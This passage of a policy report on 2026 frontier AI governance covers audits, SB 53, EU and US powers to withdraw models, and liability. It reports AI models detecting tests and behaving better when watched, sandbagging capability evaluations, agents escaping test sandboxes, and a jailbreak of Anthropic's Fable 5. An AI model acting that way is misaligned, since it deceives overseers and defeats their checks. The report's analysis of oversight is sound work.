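The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Fear of public embarrassment may make six well-known companies hire auditors. It is less likely to make one of them delay a valuable model because an auditor found a problem, particularly if the public never sees the report.

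Still, the accord asks for outside audits about a year before Illinois will, and it covers training as well as release. California's SB 53 could also make some of the accord's promises legally binding. If a company wrote the audit commitment into its safety framework under that law, it would have to honor the commitment for as long as it stayed in the framework.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a skipped test or a misleading report long before an auditor arrives. SB 53's legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe whistleblower protections as a key way to increase transparency. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

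The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the biosecurity team would probably qualify, but a server engineer who happened to find that someone had switched off the monitoring might not. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a frontier developer can do something dangerous, such as raising its own risk limit before a release, without breaking the law. The EU's general whistleblowing rules also cover breaches of the AI Act, but the same problem arises when conduct isn't clearly a breach.

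Protection from dismissal doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against the launch because cold weather might cause the seals to fail. NASA heard their concerns in an emergency teleconference and launched anyway. Barkett and colleagues found that in all three disasters they studied, including Challenger and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, people raised concerns through the proper channels and their organisations followed proper procedures in overruling them. Barkett and colleagues therefore propose requiring companies to answer safety objections in writing and refer them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship the product.

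### Models that recognise a test

No matter who runs an evaluation, the result is useful only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model tries to evade monitoring in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will see the behaviour in only 1% of their trials. In 200 trials they would record about two cases instead of 20, and might dismiss them as flukes. An independent auditor who repeated the test would get the same misleading result.

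The problem also affects tests of what a model can do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that safety cases for frontier AI often rely on the claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A model that deliberately gave poor answers about viruses would appear to lack them. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims governments now ask for.

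That conclusion seems too strong for some claims. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, evaluators know it is capable of the task, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Reassuring results are harder to trust, and companies need them to justify a release.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real work, and developers can keep monitoring a model after they start using it. Inspectors can also test the safeguards directly, for example by asking skilled engineers to try to break out of a sandbox. This kind of test doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but a capable model may find a route that the engineers missed, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July. A law that requires only a model's test scores would miss this other evidence.

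### Have developers kept their promises?

The clearest public test of SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework the law requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it one of three risk tiers for each. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group counts at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

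OpenAI is "confident" that it complied. It assessed the models under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. It says the newer framework explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older document has no assessment for loss of control. This omission is important because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July.

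No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is correct, OpenAI failed to follow a procedure it had chosen itself, and three violations could cost it up to $3 million. An outside group found the apparent breach by comparing public documents, without access to the models, so SB 53's publication duties have already made one kind of checking possible. Such checking can reveal that a risk tier is missing, but not whether the right tier would have been one or three.

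In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting public safety at risk by failing to contain its models in their test environments, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes CNBC. The case shows that a state is willing to sue a leading developer, but it is too recent to show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes developers more careful.

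In a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53 published a little over a year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step. But they say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify several decisions that will shape how the law works in practice, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

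Ziosi and colleagues offer guidance on carrying out the law but don't measure its effect on developers. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They did the work before moving, and people with this expertise have few places to work, but the overlap is still a reason to seek evidence from others too.

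Research on the frameworks is less encouraging. Bengio and colleagues judged their effectiveness uncertain and found they varied greatly in scope, thresholds and enforceability. The aviation and nuclear industries state an acceptable level of risk as a number, but most of the frameworks don't. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a common template for reports on internal use, based partly on those that Anthropic and others already publish, so that readers can compare companies. At present, a long report may mean that a company has a serious problem, or only that it discloses more than its competitors.

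AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still recommends starting with mandatory transparency. That is a judgement about how to design a law, and it doesn't show that developers now take fewer risks.

### Scoring the rules on paper

One analyst tried to measure how well existing governance covers the risks by scoring 21 instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the AI Act, voluntary declarations and companies' own frameworks. Each instrument scored 0 for no mention of a risk, 1 for a mention only, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score across all 609 combinations was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight broad categories, only 2% of the scores reached the top level.

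The low average fits the finding by Schwab and colleagues that binding duties are rare, but it is a poor measure of how well any particular risk is covered. If one strict law scored 3 on a danger and the other 20 instruments scored 0, the average would be only 0.14, even though an enforceable rule covered the danger. If all 21 only mentioned the danger, the average would be higher, at 1. The method also gives the Bletchley Declaration, which has no enforcement, the same weight as the AI Act.

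Many of the risks, such as job losses, have little to do with catastrophe and pull the average down. The average for the alignment and control category was 1.04. One analyst assigned the scores and published the reasoning so that others could check it, but another reader might have scored the same documents differently. Most importantly, the scores measure what the documents contain, not what companies do. Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the AI Act, but only the AI Act lets officials fine companies.

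*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system that compares how much weight policies give to goals such as safety, national security and competition. The paper states explicitly that the system doesn't assess whether the policies work.

Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers openly documented damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. An AI company could similarly file every report on time while growing used to agents that occasionally escaped from tests. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose three well-known failures, their cases show how this can happen but not how often.

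### Why no study measures the effect on catastrophe

No AI incident has yet met California's definition of a catastrophe, and researchers would learn very little about whether the laws work from a few more years without one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a law, and a good law would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the law did nothing and 95% if it worked. Someone who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working should then raise that to only 51%.

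Researchers often measure a rule's effect by comparing similar groups with and without it. That is hard to do with companies just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, because only a handful of companies train models large enough for the law to cover. Most of those operate in every major market, so it is also hard to find similar companies outside the law's reach. They also had safety frameworks before the laws required them, so it is hard to know which practices they would have kept anyway.

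Researchers can instead measure steps that should make a catastrophe less likely. Each measure has its own weakness:

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported on time | Developers have already reported most of the incidents that outsiders discover | Some incidents stay hidden from everyone |
| Time taken to notice an escaped agent | It falls from months to minutes | Companies can time only the escapes they detect |
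| Resistance of safeguards to attack | Independent testers need much longer to get around them | Real attackers may be more skilled or more patient |
| Releases delayed or restricted after a test | Companies act on bad results | They might have done so without the law |

The number of incident reports would be a poor measure on its own, because a sharp rise could mean that models had become more dangerous, that monitoring had improved, or that legislators had widened the definition of an incident. California could make its yearly summaries more useful by also publishing how each incident was discovered, how long the developer took to notice it, and what the developer changed afterwards.

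The last measure in the table comes closest to the purpose of these laws, but companies have little reason to announce that they held a model back, and doing so may reveal something to competitors. Regulators could ask for this information in confidence and publish totals. A developer can describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision, so regulators would also need to know what the company had planned before the test, which an auditor could check against the original release schedule.

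## Who can stop a dangerous model

If a test shows that a model is dangerous and its developer wants to sell it anyway, someone else needs the power to stop the sale. The European Commission has had that power since August 2026. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't give it to anyone. The US federal government has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 it used its powers over exports to make a company take two models offline.

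### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The required steps depend on the measure. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure, and a provider would probably argue in court that a withdrawal without an evaluation was disproportionate. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.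 If the provider offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules that came into force in August, lets officials evaluating a model demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they were testing.

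In an emergency, the same rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the provider appears, on a first examination, to have broken the Act.

Suppose that a month after the European release of Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at biology, someone publishes a reliable way around its filters. Officials could use the emergency route if the company had hidden an earlier test in which the filters failed, because that would be an apparent breach. If the company had followed every rule, officials would have to rely on Article 93.

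A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings and, on request, access to the file. The rules don't set a similar period for responding to an urgent interim order, so a model could be taken off the market before its provider has made a full defence.

These powers apply only to the EU market. The Commission could stop the sale of Heron in Paris, but its developer could still sell it to Americans and train its successor in San Francisco. Losing European customers would hurt a commercial developer, but withdrawing an open-weight model would do little about the copies people had already downloaded. By early December, the Commission's first cases, involving OpenAI and Anthropic, had not yet led to restrictions on a model.

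### What California can order

California can punish a developer under SB 53, but no state official can use that law to delay or recall a model. If the attorney general sues for a penalty, the developer can defend itself in court and appeal.

The attorney general can also use California's older unfair competition law to ask a judge to forbid an unlawful business practice. A judge might order a company to stop selling a model until it ran the tests its own framework promised. But the attorney general would first have to show that the company had broken the law, and a company may not have broken it if its framework permits a dangerous release. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI may help show how much judges are willing to order.

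New York and Illinois will require disclosure statements, and the September White House accord covers auditors, but neither measure gives anyone the power to stop a model because it is dangerous.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. The Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, then began to plan a federal review of such models. The president postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared the plan could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft allowed 90 days for review. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

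That version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

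The test measures only hacking, so even if Heron had extensive knowledge of viruses, the order wouldn't cover it unless it was also very good at hacking. The order also doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a serious problem during the 30 days.

The order disclaims mandatory licensing only in its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

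### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

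According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The requirement ​covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

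Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

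On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter to block the Amazon technique. It had also promised to give the government early access to major new models and to report serious jailbreaks.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the June order, points out that the final letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

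### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received access on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

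OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presented the limited release as a short-term step towards a broad one and said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The agents in the Hugging Face breach, which came to light eight days later, ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. Limiting customers' access had not restricted how OpenAI's own researchers used the model.

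The administration finished the review framework required by the executive order at the start of August and discussed it with companies on 4 August, but refused to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The hacking test and the threshold for coverage are classified, though The Next Web reports that the framework itself isn't. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders couldn't determine, including which models the framework covered.

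The framework leaves out open-weight models, although their release is the hardest to reverse. The administration has considered adding them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House had also not put any one agency or official in charge of AI oversight as of August, Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work together.

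The main powers to stop a model therefore look like this:

| Authority | What it can do | Standard | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | "Necessary and appropriate"; for urgent orders, an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | EU courts |
| California attorney general | Sue for penalties, or ask a judge to forbid an unlawful practice | A breach of the law | Defend the case and appeal |
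| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreign access | National security grounds in export law | Federal lawsuit, on limited grounds |
| White House offices | Ask a company to limit a release | None published | Refuse, and risk an order from Commerce |

### Is this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. Under licensing, a company may not act until a public authority approves. Some of the evidence fits. The June letter required a licence for two models. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. OpenAI then waited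 for the government's agreement before its own broad release.

But Anthropic had released both models on 9 June without a licence, and the executive order doesn't forbid other companies from doing the same. The government's power is closer to a veto that it can use at any time, including after a release. In one respect this is worse for companies than licensing, because a licensed developer would normally know that it could sell its product on stated conditions.

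The practical difference is small for the best-known developers. None of them would want to lose its newest model for 18 days, so a request from the White House is hard to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao that companies could not realistically refuse if the White House decided that a model threatened national security. But a little-known start-up could still release a model before officials had heard of it, and developers of open-weight models are outside the framework. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that of the whole industry.

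The Center for American Progress also calls the June action a stark contradiction of the executive order. The government did quickly reverse its stated policy, but the order left export powers unchanged, so the action's legality depends on whether export law allowed it.

### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A model that can find unknown software flaws might well interest Chinese military intelligence, but it is much harder to see how that justifies a ban on every foreign user, including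 the Canada-based employees of the customer that sued.

Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because the weights never leave the company's computers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

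The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, so giving them access amounts to transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing a model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States still excludes that version.

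Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information necessary to develop certain hacking tools, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But this argument supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

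The case against a worldwide ban seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it. The customer dropped its lawsuit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. A future challenger would be limited to arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court.

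### Discretion and accountability

Even a lawful power can be too easy to abuse. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If so, the government singled out one company for abilities that its competitors were also selling. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

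The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March 2026, it had declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That case didn't concern the export controls, and it doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility. But if officials publish neither their evidence nor their standard, people outside the government can't easily tell a safety decision from retaliation.

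Congress had trouble finding out too. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Commerce twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. A month later, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

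The secrecy of the August framework creates a similar problem. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party, but not the other, early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published rules would reveal it. Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

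Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, because a published hacking test would show attackers what to look for and developers what to train for. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could classify the test but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

### The case for acting quickly

The government's supporters can reasonably say that it had no time to wait for a better law. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that the public could use Fable to make a working cyberweapon, and the developer had refused to act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an unnamed official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If the danger was real, that delay could have given defenders valuable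 time to repair their systems. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

But the government was partly responsible for the emergency. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. Officials therefore had a chance to object before hundreds of millions of people had access. They may not have known about this particular jailbreak, but they knew jailbreaks were likely, and they could have agreed with Anthropic in advance on how serious one would have to be to justify withdrawing the model.

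The need to act quickly may excuse a short order based on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't explain why officials were still withholding an unclassified framework four months later.

### The case against any government vetting

Some critics oppose government review of models, even if the review is well designed. The Trump administration held much the same view when it took office. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration had. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on models themselves, arguing that open models strengthen competition and help defenders.

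These critics have some good evidence from the June episode. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could still get the same help from other models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, so the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

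This argument is weaker for other dangers. Defenders can use a model's hacking skills to repair software, often within days. They have no equally quick way to protect a population from a new virus, so keeping a model like Heron from the public for a month would probably hinder defenders less and protect more people. The critics are also right that officials can abuse a power to block models, but repealing the executive order wouldn't remove that power, because Commerce would still have its export controls.

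### When the capability comes first

In June 2026 there was no federal law for stopping a dangerous AI model, so officials used one designed to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Their letter took Fable offline only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If the company had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by blocking only foreign users, and an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Developers now have a reason to build such checks, so a similar letter might not take the next model offline.

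Export law has other limits too. It generally exempts software that a developer has already published, so it would do little to control an open-weight model after release. It also doesn't stop a company's American employees from using a dangerous model in the United States, so the Hugging Face breach could happen even while officials were supervising OpenAI's releases.

Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and bills now before Congress would create that power. If Congress had acted before April 2026, it would have had to decide in the abstract how much evidence officials needed, how long an order blocking a model could last and who could review it. It might have got some of this wrong. In June, the officials who wanted to stop the model settled those questions privately in a few days.

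The lack of a suitable law could also have hurt the government. The customer's lawsuit asked a court to block the June order. If the court had agreed and Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, officials would have quickly needed another legal basis. The most obvious alternative was the president's power to impose economic sanctions, but according to the Harvard essay, that basis is even weaker.

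## Liability and insurance when harm is catastrophic

A developer may hold back a dangerous model if it expects to pay for the damage, even if no official can stop it from releasing the model. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

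Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others wrongfully cause, is the main law that decides who pays. It has no compute threshold and needs no new agency. As Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it governs a new technology before any legislature has acted.

### What a claimant has to prove

Many tort claims are for negligence, or carelessness. California's civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care", in the words of a California State Assembly analysis. Suppose a terrorist uses Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at biology, to make a virus, and a victim's family sues the developer. Besides the injury itself, the family would have to prove:

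- Duty: the company had to take care to protect strangers as well as customers.
- Fault: a reasonable developer would have used better safeguards.
- Causation: the terrorist would have failed without Heron.
- Foreseeability: the company could have expected this kind of misuse.

Foreseeability might be the easiest of these to prove, because the company's own study found that Heron more than doubled novices' scores. Causation would probably be the hardest, since the terrorist may also have used textbooks and other models. But a company has a reason not to run tests whose results could help someone sue it. Ramakrishnan expects fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

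Product liability depends more on defects in a product than on its maker's conduct. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the court ruled that a chatbot app could be a product and let a product claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, says courts remain unsure whether to treat models as products. Claimants therefore often plead both strict product liability and negligence. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes another suicide case in which the parents alleged defective design and failure to warn, pleading each claim both ways.

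Ramakrishnan argues that product liability has limited scope in several areas, including internal deployment, open-source release and the storage of model weights. The Hugging Face breach illustrates these limits, since the victim hadn't bought anything from OpenAI and one of the models involved wasn't on sale.

The EU has settled more of this in legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for defects without proving fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can sometimes presume a defect or a causal link. But only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the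 scientific knowledge of the time, which could excuse the unexpected failures that worry AI researchers most. Each member state still sets its own negligence rules, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

American claimants depend mainly on state law, which varies. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the harm wasn't foreseeable, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about robots and the law.

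### Why the incentive weakens as the harm grows

Even a claimant who can prove everything can't collect money the company doesn't have. If an accident has probability p and causes harm H, and the company can pay at most A, then:

expected payment = p × min(H, A)

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 0.1% risk of an accident. The table compares the expected harm with what the company can expect to pay.

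| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Expected payment | Share the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |

In the $1 trillion case, a safeguard that halved the probability would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million in expected payments. If the safeguard cost $100 million, it would be worth the money for the public, but the company would lose money by adopting it. A different safeguard that limited the damage to $100 billion would save the company nothing, because damage of that size would still bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly argues in Noema that once harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the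 company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of this effect. The calculation leaves out other reasons for care, such as reputation and the wish not to kill people. It may also set A too high, since much of an AI company's value would probably disappear after a disaster.

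If a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone who could sue, the developer would pay nothing, however rich it was. A government guarantee wouldn't help either. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, another paper by Trout, notes that governments are "also judgment-proof" against existential risks.

In other cases the courts survive but can't trace the harm to a developer. A terrorist who ran an open-weight model on a private computer might leave no record of which model helped. If claimants could identify the developer in only one case in five, the expected payment in the $1 trillion example would fall from $50 million to $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

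### Liability without fault

One proposed fix is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would extend it to frontier AI. The institute argues that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of grave harm and that victims "can't prove what they can't see" inside a developer's laboratory.

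Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence as the main rule and adapt it. Much of the benefit of a foundation model goes to people other than its developer, so a company that had to pay for every harm but couldn't charge for every benefit might hold back a model that did far more good than damage. To adapt negligence, Ramakrishnan would let a jury hear a case without further evidence of carelessness when a model has done something much like a crime. This would remove much of the problem of proof that the Future of Life Institute describes, while still letting a careful company defend itself.

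Members of Congress have proposed both kinds of rule. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The draft SAFE AI Act also includes a title on liability. Democrats are preparing further liability legislation for when they take control of Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

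Strict liability would make a company more likely to pay, but it wouldn't raise the most it can pay. In the $1 trillion example, the $50 million figure is already based on the claimants winning every time.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil's (2024) more original proposal is to charge companies punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Companies would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement.

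In the $1 trillion example, the company wouldn't have to pay for $950 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in its safeguards has a 10% chance of causing a much smaller accident first, such as an escaped agent that shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. If a court added $9.5 billion to the compensation for that accident, the company's expected liability would rise by the missing $950 million (10% of $9.5 billion). The company could afford the award, and the prospect of paying it would make the $100 million safeguard worth buying.

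The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the company has. Weil concedes that liability may deter too little where a smaller accident is unlikely to come before the catastrophe. For example, a model might hide its intentions until it could take control.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. For instance, a developer could keep its agents away from hospitals without fixing its weak sandbox. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says awards should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the large one. That is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate the connection for a disaster that has never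 happened. Trout objects that such awards would be a noisy signal for companies and may violate constitutional due process.

Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should play the main role because it makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. Ramakrishnan thinks liability can't replace rules that apply before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking what developers do. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for the largest harms, because even Weil's scheme depends on a smaller accident happening first. Weil's case is strong for accidents that a company can afford to pay for, and the two approaches can operate together.

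### When insurers reduce risk

A legislature could also require developers to buy insurance. Weil proposes that the required coverage increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to buy $200 billion of coverage, a fair premium would be at least 0.1% of that, or $200 million. This is four times its expected payment without insurance, and the company would owe it even if no accident happened. A safeguard that halved the risk could cut the premium by $100 million.

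But insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if two conditions hold.

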